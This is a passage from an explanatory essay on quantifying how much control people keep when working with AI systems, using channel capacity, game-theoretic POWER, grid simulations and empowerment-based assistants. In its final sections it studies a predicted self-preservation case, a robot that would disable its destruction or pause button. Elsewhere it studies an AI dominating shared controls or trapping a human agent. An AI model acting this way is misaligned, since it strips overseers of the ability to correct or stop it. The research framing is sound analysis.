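| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The extra option raises total control at every distance, but agents close to each other now need to coordinate to get the most from their moves. So a new ability can add to total control while also creating interference.

### When the AI system is much stronger

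Many controls are continuous, and an AI system may be able to act on them much more forcefully than a person. Suppose a person and an AI system both push on a ship's rudder while waves push on it at random. The rudder's angle is Y = X1 + X2 + Z, where X1 is the person's push, X2 is the AI system's push, and Z is the effect of the waves. *The entropic doubling constant and robustness of Gaussian codebooks for additive-noise channels* (2024) uses this set-up and limits each sender's power, which is the average square of its pushes. An AI system with power 100 therefore typically pushes ten times as hard as a person with power 1.

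If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the limits have simple formulas. The total is ½ log2(1 + (P1 + P2)/N), where P1 is the person's power, P2 is the AI system's and N is the noise. If the AI system's pushes are unpredictable, they act as extra noise for the person, and her control is ½ log2(1 + P1/(N + P2)). If she knows them, her control is ½ log2(1 + P1/N).

The table gives the results in bits when her power and the noise are both 1. In the last row, the AI system sees her push first, then uses its full power to push in the same direction and in proportion to hers.

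| | AI power 1 | AI power 10 | AI power 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both act independently | 0.79 | 1.79 | 3.34 |
| Person's control, AI pushes unpredictable | 0.29 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Person's control, AI pushes known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person's control, AI system amplifies her pushes | 1.16 | 2.10 | 3.47 |

As the AI system gets stronger, total control rises in every case. The person loses almost all of her control if the system's pushes are unpredictable, even as the total more than quadruples. She benefits from all of the system's strength if it amplifies her pushes.

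When she knows the AI system's pushes, her steady 0.5 bits give her less control over the rudder than they may appear to. Suppose the AI system turns the rudder ten degrees to port and she can move it by about one degree. She has as wide a range of angles to choose from as before, but the AI system has set that range near ten degrees, and she can't bring the rudder back to the middle.

A stronger AI system can also cancel her push with a smaller share of its power, if it sees the push first. A system with power 1 has to use all of its power to do this. A system with power 100 needs a hundredth of its power, and the rest gives it 3.32 bits of influence over the rudder, almost as much as the two could have together if they acted independently.

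The person and the AI system may care about different outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper by Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin, therefore uses an interference channel. Each agent tries to influence its own future state, and the other agents' actions add noise to that state. When each agent has one control and the effects are equal, this gives the formula for unpredictable pushes.

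When there are several controls, an agent can also choose how to divide its power among them. In the paper's method, each agent in turn picks the division that gives it the most influence, given what the others are currently doing. The calculation stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more influence by changing only its own division.

For example, suppose a person with power 1 and an AI system with power 10 can both turn two dials, each with noise 1. If each considers only its own influence, the AI system spreads its power over both dials. The person then has about 0.12 bits of influence and the AI system has between 2.1 and 2.2. If the AI system left one dial to her, she would have 0.5 bits and it would have 1.73. The AI system would lose about a fifth of its influence and hers would roughly quadruple, while the total would hardly change.

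Shah and colleagues simulated a physical version of such a contest. Two agents each controlled a motor at the hinge of their own pendulum, and an elastic cord joined the pendulums' tips. Each agent tried to maximise its influence over its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the cord restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, but each agent generally had less influence than a dominant agent did.

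The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's influence instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum now reached the upright position even with some motors that had been too weak to lift it before. A stronger right-hand agent had held the left-hand pendulum down under the first policy, but now it allowed the pendulum to get upright with even weaker motors.

Helping one party can still leave others worse off, as it did for the bystanders in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. In a simulated flock of 100, Shah and colleagues had all but one of the agents maximise one leader's influence over its own heading. The leader gained influence and flew against the direction of the others. They gave up their own freedom of direction and flew in line with each other.

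Yang and colleagues prove that such a loss must occur under a certain condition. They consider actions that increase the user's influence and reduce the bystander's, counting later effects. For example, an AI scheduling assistant takes such an action when it reserves a scarce meeting room for a manager whose colleagues also need it. If each extra booking reduces the colleagues' influence by at least 2 bits over time, and the assistant makes five more of these bookings than a comparison assistant, the colleagues lose at least 10 bits. They are then worse off overall unless the assistant's other actions restore at least that much. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend it or know that the colleagues exist.

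Whether control is scarce therefore depends on the wiring, on how predictable the AI system is and on its policy. Designers can work on each of these without making the system weaker. They can give people outputs of their own, such as a set of meeting rooms that the assistant can't book. Where an output has to be shared, the system can follow a rule that people know or show them its next action in time for them to respond. It can also have a policy of leaving some choices alone.

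### Value, memory and time

Like any measure in bits, these figures don't account for what people want. At the approval gate, a person has 0 bits if the AI system refuses everything, whether she needs office chairs or only wants to prevent bad purchases.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a person pursuing one of N goals needs at most log2 N bits of a channel, however much the channel can carry. Someone with four possible goals, for example, needs at most 2 bits.

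The channels discussed so far also stay the same from one round to the next, while real controls change as people and machines use them. A valve may wear out, or an AI system may alter the software through which people give it orders. *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback* (2007) extends the capacity region to channels with memory. It finds that whether senders gain anything from seeing earlier outputs depends on the channel. This feedback enlarges the region in one of the paper's examples but leaves it unchanged in another.

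Ordinary mutual information has no direction, so when an agent reacts to what it observes, the measure can't separate the effect of the agent's actions on the world from the effect of the world on its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) therefore defines empowerment with directed information, which counts only the information that flows from the actions to later observations.

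With memory, an action can also affect who will have control later. Capdepuy built a small example with two agents and two states of the world. Agent A has most of the influence over the next state in one of them, and agent B does in the other. When A has most of the influence, it can keep it for another round with a probability of 70% or 80%, depending on what B does.

If B always resists, A keeps the upper hand for a little over three rounds on average. If A had a 99% chance of keeping it each round, the average would be 100 rounds. An AI system with this kind of advantage over a person could keep control for a long time without ever taking all of it in a single round.

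## How agreement on goals changes the sum

Two automatic steering systems may leave a captain with the same small influence over her ship's rudder, and a measure of that influence in bits would be the same for both. But if only one heads for the port she wants, she has far more reason to object to the other.

### POWER for one agent and for several

POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the best value an agent can expect to reach, averaged over the goals it might have. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose theorems Thorstad disputes, developed it for single agents. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, give a simplified version:

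POWER = E over r from D of [max over a of r(a)]

Here r is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving every action a score, and D gives the probability of each goal. POWER is the best score the agent could get if it had a given goal, averaged over all possible goals.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want soup or salad, and scores the dish she wants at 1 and the other at 0. A menu with both dishes gives her a POWER of 1, and a menu with only soup gives her 0.5. If the menu has soup and a sandwich that she would score at 0.6 either way, her POWER is 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. Both two-item menus give her the same empowerment, 1 bit. Their POWER differs, but calculating it requires choosing D, and a different choice can reverse a ranking, as it did for Tarsney's easily pleased and hard-to-please agents.

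With several agents, what one can achieve depends on what the others do. Stavrianos and Turner therefore hold the other players' strategies fixed. Each player has a goal, knows how likely the others are to have each of theirs, and acts without seeing their actions. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal she might have, and may include chance. The POWER of player i is then:

POWER(i) = E over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

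Player i's goal is tᵢ, her action is aᵢ, and σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies. The function fᵢ gives her expected reward. In a team project, for example, a worker has the most POWER if her teammates do whatever she asks and the least if they sabotage her. Usually they have goals of their own, and her POWER is somewhere in between.

POWER measures what a player could get by playing as well as possible against the others. Her own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so she can have a lot of POWER and still do badly.

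Turner first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of everyone else. By that definition, a person would have little power if a strong AI system could thwart her, even if it left her alone. But as long as the system leaves her alone, she has high POWER, because the formula depends only on what the system actually does. Anyone who worries about domination, in Bales's sense, may prefer Turner's earlier definition.

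### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game whose rewards total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c if and only if they are at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof has four steps:

1. For any goal a player might have, the best she could get against the others' strategies is at least what her actual strategy gets.
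2. Averaged over her goals, her POWER is therefore at least her actual expected reward.
3. This holds for every player, so total POWER is at least the total of the actual expected rewards. That total is always c.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player could have done better with any of her possible goals, which is what it means to be at a Nash equilibrium in this kind of game.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so c is 0.

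| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Total POWER | What they actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and −1 |
| Both play heads three times in four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 and −0.25 |
| Both toss their coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Matcher always plays heads, other player tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Matcher always plays heads, other player always plays tails | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 and 1 |

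When both players always play heads, the matcher already gets 1, while the other player gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although they can't both win. The excess over c always equals the total payoff the players miss by playing badly, and here the other player accounts for the whole excess of 2.

Stavrianos and Turner take the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. That is true of perfect play, but a single improvement in one player's strategy can increase total POWER. In the table's fourth row, the matcher always plays heads and the other player tosses a coin. If the other player notices and switches to tails, she wins every round, and total POWER rises from 1 to 2. The matcher's POWER has gone up because her opponent is now predictable. If the matcher is a person who doesn't know what the AI system opposite her is doing,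 she can't use that POWER.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected that it was "pretty obvious" that better play in a zero-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had expected POWER to add up to the constant however people played. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of POWER as the earlier work on single agents. Shimi then reread the post, found that he had misunderstood it, and said he was now a bit more excited about it. He had taken POWER to mean something like whether a player will win, when it means how well she could do if the other players didn't change how they played.

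Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, worried instead that total POWER rises as everyone plays worse. Two chess beginners each have the POWER to win, since perfect play would beat either of them, yet one will lose. Kokotajlo suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner objected that this would be misleading, because shares are constant-sum by construction. Turner is right about shares, but Kokotajlo's point also stands. In such a game, a larger total of POWER is a sign of missed opportunities and makes nobody better off on average.

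The theorem also leaves out the power that comes from committing first. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver is convinced that her opponent will tear off his steering wheel, she has to swerve. Her opponent benefits by changing what she does, and a formula that holds her strategy fixed can't capture that benefit.

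Few dealings between people and AI systems are constant-sum in the theorem's sense. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory are utilities, and transferring a resource can change total utility even when the total amount of the resource stays the same. Suppose a person and an AI system share ten hours on a computer, and only one of them can use it at a time. If the person needs only four hours and the AI system needs only six, both can be fully satisfied.

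### When the players want the same thing

In each outcome of a common-payoff game, all the players get the same payoff. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. If both steer to their own left or both to their own right, they pass each other and each gets 1. If one steers left and the other right, they collide and each gets 0.

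| Strategies | Each driver's POWER | Total POWER | What each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One goes left, the other right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If both go left, each has as much POWER as the game allows, and neither has it at the other's expense. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) notes that every common-payoff game has an outcome that is best for everyone, and that this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

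Stavrianos and Turner suspect that when rewards are identical, total POWER equals the sum of what each player would have in her own best case. This is true if the drivers both go left or both go right. But identical goals don't guarantee this maximum, because the total is lower if each driver tosses a coin. Tossing coins is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither driver can improve her odds when the other chooses at random.

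Most situations mix the two kinds of game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) explains that any two-player game splits into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If an outcome is worth 6 to a person and 2 to an AI system, the shared part is their average, 4 each, and the opposed part is +2 for the person and −2 for the AI system. The split depends on the units, so it doesn't by itself measure how much of a relationship is conflict. If we multiply all of the AI system's payoffs by ten, its preferences don't change, but the same outcome now splits into a shared part of 13 each and an opposed part of −7 for the person and +7 for the AI system.

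A commenter asked Stavrianos whether a player who gains POWER tends to reduce other players' POWER in games that are not constant-sum. He answered that he and Turner conjectured this but had proved only a limiting case. The commenter doubted that it would hold outside of games, because in life a new idea can open up options that nobody had before.

### A human and an AI system on a grid

Simulations can show what happens between the extremes. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes the last in a series of simulations that Edouard Harris ran with Simon Suo's help at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded.

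The first two-agent simulation used a three-by-three grid. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. Each could be in any of the nine cells, and they could share one, so there were 81 joint positions. A goal was a list of random scores between 0 and 1, one for each joint position. Harris drew a goal for each agent and trained the human agent to maximize its reward while the AI agent moved at random. He then froze the human agent's policy and trained the AI agent to maximize its own reward against that policy. He chose this order because he assumed that a powerful AI system learns so much faster than people that people seem to stand still.

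After repeating this for many pairs of goals, he calculated each agent's POWER at every joint position s. For the human, the formula is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the human collects from s onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the human gets whatever happens next. The fraction in front converts the result into an average reward per step.

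When the two agents always had identical goals, their POWER had a correlation of 1 across the 81 positions. This follows from the set-up, because they moved at the same time and always got the same reward. The human had more POWER when either agent was in the middle of the grid, where there are more places to go.

The human agent gained slightly more from the AI agent's freedom of movement than from its own. Its POWER was 0.9139 when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swapped places. Harris attributes this to the AI agent being able to look after the human's interests better than the human could. The difference is less than 1%, but its direction is what we would expect if an AI agent that shares the human's goals can also act on them more effectively.

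This result depends on the AI agent's goal changing whenever the human's does. Suppose an AI system decides whether a person gets tea or coffee, and she is equally likely to want either. If it always serves what she wants, her POWER is 1. If it always serves tea, her POWER is 0.5, even on a day when she happens to want tea. (Whether a POWER of 1 that depends entirely on someone else's service is really hers is a further question.)

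When Harris drew the two goals independently, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. The human now had less POWER when the AI agent was in the centre. The AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, because it could exploit the frozen policy almost perfectly. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment by default", meaning that the agents tend to disagree about which positions are good to be in even though their final goals are unrelated.

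Harris found it remarkable that this happened even though the agents couldn't block or push each other. But the human's rewards depended on both agents' positions, so every move by the AI agent changed what the human could get from its own moves. If the human had cared only about its own position, the AI agent could not have affected its POWER, however different their goals were. The experiment therefore shows the effect of unrelated goals when each agent cares about something the other can change, as with the two switches on one lamp.

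Harris also looked for the amount of agreement at which the conflict disappears. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. It would be easy to read this as saying that an AI system needs to share only a fifth of our values. But Harris produced a goal correlation of 0.2 by giving the agents identical goals in 20% of the draws and unrelated goals in the other 80%. His intermediate results are averages of the two extremes, weighted in the same proportions:

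POWER at correlation β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent goals)

Each AI agent in the experiment agreed with the human either completely or not at all. The break-even point would probably be different if every agent had shared only some of the human's goals. Harris says the curve depends strongly on how he mixed the two cases.

Another serious limitation is that the human agent's policy stays fixed. Its POWER in these experiments measures how well that old policy does after the AI agent arrives, whereas Stavrianos and Turner measure the best a player could do. A person who adapted would lose less. Harris thinks the set-up suits the long run, when AI systems might learn much faster than people, but accepts that it doesn't fit the transition.

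Correlation is also a poor measure of agreement, as Harris acknowledges. Suppose a person and an AI system score 100 outcomes. They give the same scores, from 1 to 99, to 99 of the outcomes, but the AI system gives the last one 100 and the person gives it 0. Their scores have a correlation of 0.94, yet if the AI system can choose any outcome, it chooses the one the person likes least.

We also can't infer the sum from a correlation between two agents' POWER. If a move raises the AI agent's POWER by 0.2 and lowers the human's by 0.01, it counts towards a negative correlation, but the total rises by 0.19.

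### When the agents can block each other

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and kept their goals independent. In some runs the agents could share a cell, as before. In others they couldn't, so they could block each other. Harris and Suo also varied how far ahead the agents looked. With γ at 0.1, a reward one step later is worth a tenth as much, and with γ at 0.99 it is worth almost the same. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

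| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Being able to block each other made short-sighted agents less opposed. In one comparison, the human stayed in the same cell while the AI agent was either next to it in a corridor or further off at a junction. When the two could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI agent in the corridor (0.680, compared with 0.653 at the junction), where the AI agent had fewer options. When they couldn't share a cell, the human had slightly less POWER with the AI agent in the corridor (0.640, compared with 0.651), because the AI agent was in the way. The AI agent also had less POWER when the two were side by side, so both had more when they were further apart.

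Far-sighted agents became more opposed. The AI agent had the most POWER when the human was in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI agent was close enough to trap the human there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly once the discount factor γ rose above about 0.9. A more short-sighted AI agent gained no visible advantage from being able to trap the human.

Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The results show that the same physical rule can bring two agents' interests closer or push them apart, depending on how far ahead the agents plan. We can't infer from them which effect is more common outside mazes.

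Turner has since added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his website. He now considers it a misconception that a reward function specifies an AI system's goal, because in training reward works more like a setting for how much the system changes in response to each example. Results about agents that maximise a reward function apply to real AI systems only to the extent that training produces such agents.

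### Measuring agreement

If goal agreement determines how much control people and AI systems have to compete for, measuring that agreement would help. Turner asked other researchers how to do this in a forum question, *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*. Common-payoff games would be at one end of the scale and constant-sum games at the other.

Even the two ends of the scale, constant-sum games and common-payoff games, can overlap. One reply described a game that is both, because each player gets 1 whatever either of them does.

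The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that Turner accepted as an answer. It looks at what player B does, given what player A has done:

alignment of B with A = (what A gets − the least B could have given A) / (the most B could have given A − the least B could have given A)

The score is 1 if B does the best possible thing for A and 0 if B does the worst. Unlike a correlation, B's score toward A can differ from A's score toward B. For example, an AI system might do everything it can for a person who does nothing for it.

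Under this measure, two players can be perfectly aligned even in a zero-sum game. If the matcher in matching pennies plays heads and the other player deliberately does the same, the other player gets a payoff of -1 but an alignment score of 1. Similarly, when a person and an AI system have opposed payoffs in a task, they don't have to come into conflict if the AI system is willing to lose.

But Kosoy's score is based on conduct, which can have causes other than agreement. Another reply to Turner describes an AI system that is stronger than its owner. If it steals from her, she loses 10 and it gains 2. If she steals from it, it retaliates and she loses 100, so the AI system steals and she doesn't. Now suppose she becomes as strong as the AI system, so that either can gain 2 by stealing, and the other loses 10. If both reason in a way that allows them to cooperate, neither steals. The AI system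 would then count as aligned with her on a score based on conduct, although its goals are the same and only her strength has changed. If she became weak again, it would go back to stealing.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures alignment and capability separately in a setting where several people, the principals, each delegate to their own AI agent. An agent's alignment with its principal depends on the distance between their preferences, after rescaling to remove differences in units. Alignment is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. An agent's capability is the share of the reward available to it that it obtains.

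This makes the thief's alignment score independent of who is stronger, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hundredth outcome. If the distance counts every outcome equally, which is one natural choice, the alignment score is a simple function of the correlation, and the AI system that picks the person's least favourite outcome out of 100 scores 0.83. Giving more weight to the outcomes the AI system is likely to bring about would catch this case, but the score would again depend partly on ability, because what the system can do affects which outcomes are likely.

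Sourbut and colleagues also measure how far a group's goals conflict. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the coast road, each loses 2. The cars' ideal welfare, the average if each got its favourite outcome, is 6. The best average they can achieve is 4, with one car on each road. The difference of 2 reflects the conflict between their goals.

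The cars won't reach even that average if each pursues only its own payoff. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If each passenger wants exactly what her car wants, both cars are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, but their passengers still get stuck in traffic. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can be arbitrarily large. So when someone says that an AI system shares "our" goals, it matters whether they mean the goals of its own user or goals that its user shares with everyone else.

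### How agents that agree can still clash

The drivers on the narrow road want the same thing, but they can still collide. Each has a POWER of 1 at that moment, since either could have avoided the crash by steering the other way. The problem is that neither can tell which side the other will choose. A convention or a signal would fix this, and so would an AI system that always goes left and says so. Making the AI system more capable in other respects doesn't help, and neither does bringing its goals closer to the person's, since they already match.

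Different beliefs can cause a worse clash. Suppose a doctor and an AI system both care only about a patient's recovery. The doctor thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of working and treatment B a 50% chance. The AI system thinks the reverse. Whichever treatment the patient gets, their estimates of its chance of working add up to 1.3. By their own estimates, then, they are in a constant-sum game, and each has as much reason to want control of the decision as if their goals were opposed.

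The resemblance is limited because the doctor and the AI system could compare their evidence, and whichever of them learned of a mistake would gladly give way. Two parties with opposed goals can share everything they know and still disagree about what to do. But the conflict between the doctor and the AI system will also last if the system can't explain its reasons or the doctor can't check them.

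A reader of Harris's work asked whether two agents with identical goals might fight over resources. Suppose both want to build the same house, but neither can see how the other thinks. Each might worry that the house won't turn out right unless it is there to oversee the work, and so start protecting itself and stockpiling materials. Harris replied that his model barely addressed this. His AI agent knew everything relevant about the human's policy, and the human trained as though the AI agent didn't exist, so neither had to guess what the other was doing.

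Shared goals don't make resources less limited, either. Harris mentions two friends playing the video game Minecraft, who do better when they build together. On the whole they may want each other to have more options, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't.

When agents work together smoothly, control may end up concentrated in one of them. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that training a team of AI agents only to do well at a shared task can give one agent so much power that it would ruin the result for everyone if it failed or acted maliciously. They argue for training that explicitly limits this concentration of power.

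Suppose a hospital's scheduling scores 10 when an AI system handles all of it and 9 when staff handle part of it. If the AI system never fails, everyone who cares about the result should want it to handle everything. But suppose it fails one day in five, and on those days the scheduling scores 0 if the AI system handles everything and 6 if staff do their part. The average is then 8 with the AI system alone and 8.4 with staff involved, so it is better to leave some control with the staff, even though everyone agrees on what the schedule is for.

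## How AI tools widen what people can do

A tool raises a person's outcome control when it adds outcomes they can reach and leaves the choice among them to that person. For example, a hospital could have software list many workable rotas and let the head nurse choose one. Suppose she can work out three by hand in an afternoon, and the software finds 200. If she can compare them all, her choice grows from 1.6 bits to 7.6. The hospital can therefore let its staff keep some control over scheduling without reserving part of the work for them.

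The extra rotas only help if she can tell them apart. If she has time to read ten, choosing among them gives her 3.3 bits. If the differences mean nothing to her and she always takes the top one, the software in effect picks the rota, and she has less say than when she wrote it with a pencil. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives a physical example in which a robot operates four doors for a person. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and doors C and D lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more options than opening B and C.

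### Helping without knowing the goal

Assistants usually try to infer what a person wants from her actions, and a robot that infers wrongly may open the wrong door. Du and colleagues instead rewarded an assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, so that she could reach more places regardless of where she wanted to go.

An experiment compared the two approaches on a grid. A simulated person tries to reach a goal but is surrounded on all four sides by blocks that only the assistant can move. The table shows the results of 100 trials with each kind of assistant.

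| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when she does |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

An assistant that guesses the person's goal wrongly can push a block onto the actual goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, so both stay stuck. The empowerment assistant avoids this but takes nearly twice as long as one that infers the goal correctly.

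Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. Its training rewarded successful landings, but it didn't receive the flags' location. One version's training added a bonus for positions from which random sequences of actions led to widely spread places, as a quick substitute for calculating empowerment. Players landed 33% of the time with this version and 17% without the bonus.

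The bonus mainly taught the copilot to steady the craft. Players found this made parts of the game easier, though some said they had less control of the side thrusters. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. The study therefore shows that the bonus helped players reach their goal, but only suggests that it gave them more control. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground.

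The substitute measure also fails on harder problems. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found that with five or more blocks on the grid, an assistant trained on this measure did worse than one that moved at random. They replaced the measure with "effective empowerment", the amount of information a person's actual actions carry about later states. For example, a working heading dial gives a pilot no effective empowerment if the pilot never touches it.

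Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and goal attainment:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is the constant 2.718. An assistant that raises her effective empowerment also raises the minimum reward she can expect. The proof assumes that the assistant plans far enough ahead, that any state can eventually be reached, and that the person's goals are spread evenly over all states. The expected reward is also an average over all the goals she might have, so the theorem guarantees nothing about her actual goal.

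In tests on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, the new assistant worked with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the cook worked with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards, and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues. The tests included no real people, who might act differently from the simulated cook.

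*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

The method needs only finished programs. It picks a random point in a program, and a language model estimates how likely each following piece of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three have a combined probability of 0.85, and the fourth lowers it to 0.42, so the assistant writes only the first three.

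Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Most of the programmers (78%) preferred the trained assistant, although it wrote less for them. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions (about 17 each) and 6.2% of the other's (about 21 each).

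In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on contest problems by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained by ordinary imitation. Ellis and colleagues caution that real code often looks very different from contest code. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter to a particular person. If nine programmers in ten would choose the same default setting, an assistant with a threshold of 0.8 will fill it in, and the tenth programmer will have to notice the setting and change it.

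### Counting the options a person can use

Ordinary empowerment counts all 200 of the nurse's rotas whether or not she can make sense of them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on the goals she would actually reach:

W = log2 of [sum over g of V(g)^ζ]

Here g is a possible goal, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach g if it were her goal, given her knowledge, her mistakes and other people's behaviour. POWER also covers many possible goals but assumes that she acts as well as possible. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With ζ = 2, a person who is sure to reach whichever of four goals she picks has 2 bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and she has 0 bits.

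Under this measure, a menu can be too long. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others.

| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power (ζ = 2) | Ordinary empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits | 3 bits |
| 100 | 8% | −0.53 bits | 6.64 bits |

Her power is highest with eight options. With 100, she has less power than someone with a single guaranteed outcome, although her ordinary empowerment is more than double what it was with eight. In general, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where e^β is nine in this example.

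An assistant that serves one person can reduce a bystander's influence, as Yang and colleagues found, so Heitzig and Potham also had to decide how to combine people's power. Their objective gives each person a penalty of 2^(−ξW), where W is the person's power in bits, so people with little power have large penalties. With ξ at 1, taking away someone's last choice between two options raises their penalty from ½ to 1. A gain to one other person with 1 bit of power can't make up for that, because it can't reduce that person's penalty by more than ½, but gains to two such people could. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 1,000 others therefore requires a ξ of about 10.

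The robot maximises total human power only "softly", meaning it favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose them. Any measure of power will leave out something that matters, and a robot that pushed the score as high as possible might ruin whatever the measure left out.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in simple situations. It would commit in advance to responding in certain ways, for example by labelling its buttons, because people can't use a button without knowing what it does. It would also sometimes check an order before obeying it. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and reaching a goal is worth 1% less for each step of delay. The robot would then ask her to confirm once before obeying, because by the formula in the 2026 paper, her ability to get what she wants is 0.964 if it asks once, compared with 0.891 if it obeys immediately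 and 0.958 if it asks twice.

Other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because once destroyed it could never help them again. If its help were valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. An objective defined entirely by human power could therefore lead a machine to take away people's control over it. This increases their power only if the robot is right about how useful it is, and people most need the button when the robot is wrong. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. It might also gain more power than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

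In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This shows the method can work, but a grid with one person can't test the predictions about buttons, false beliefs or sharing power among many people.

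### Keeping options open and using them up

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an AI system could help people mostly without learning their goals. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that the best plans for very different long-term goals all begin with gaining health, money, knowledge and influence. An AI system that helped people get these things would serve their long-term goals, whatever they were. It would also avoid locking in a mistaken picture of human values, which change over time.

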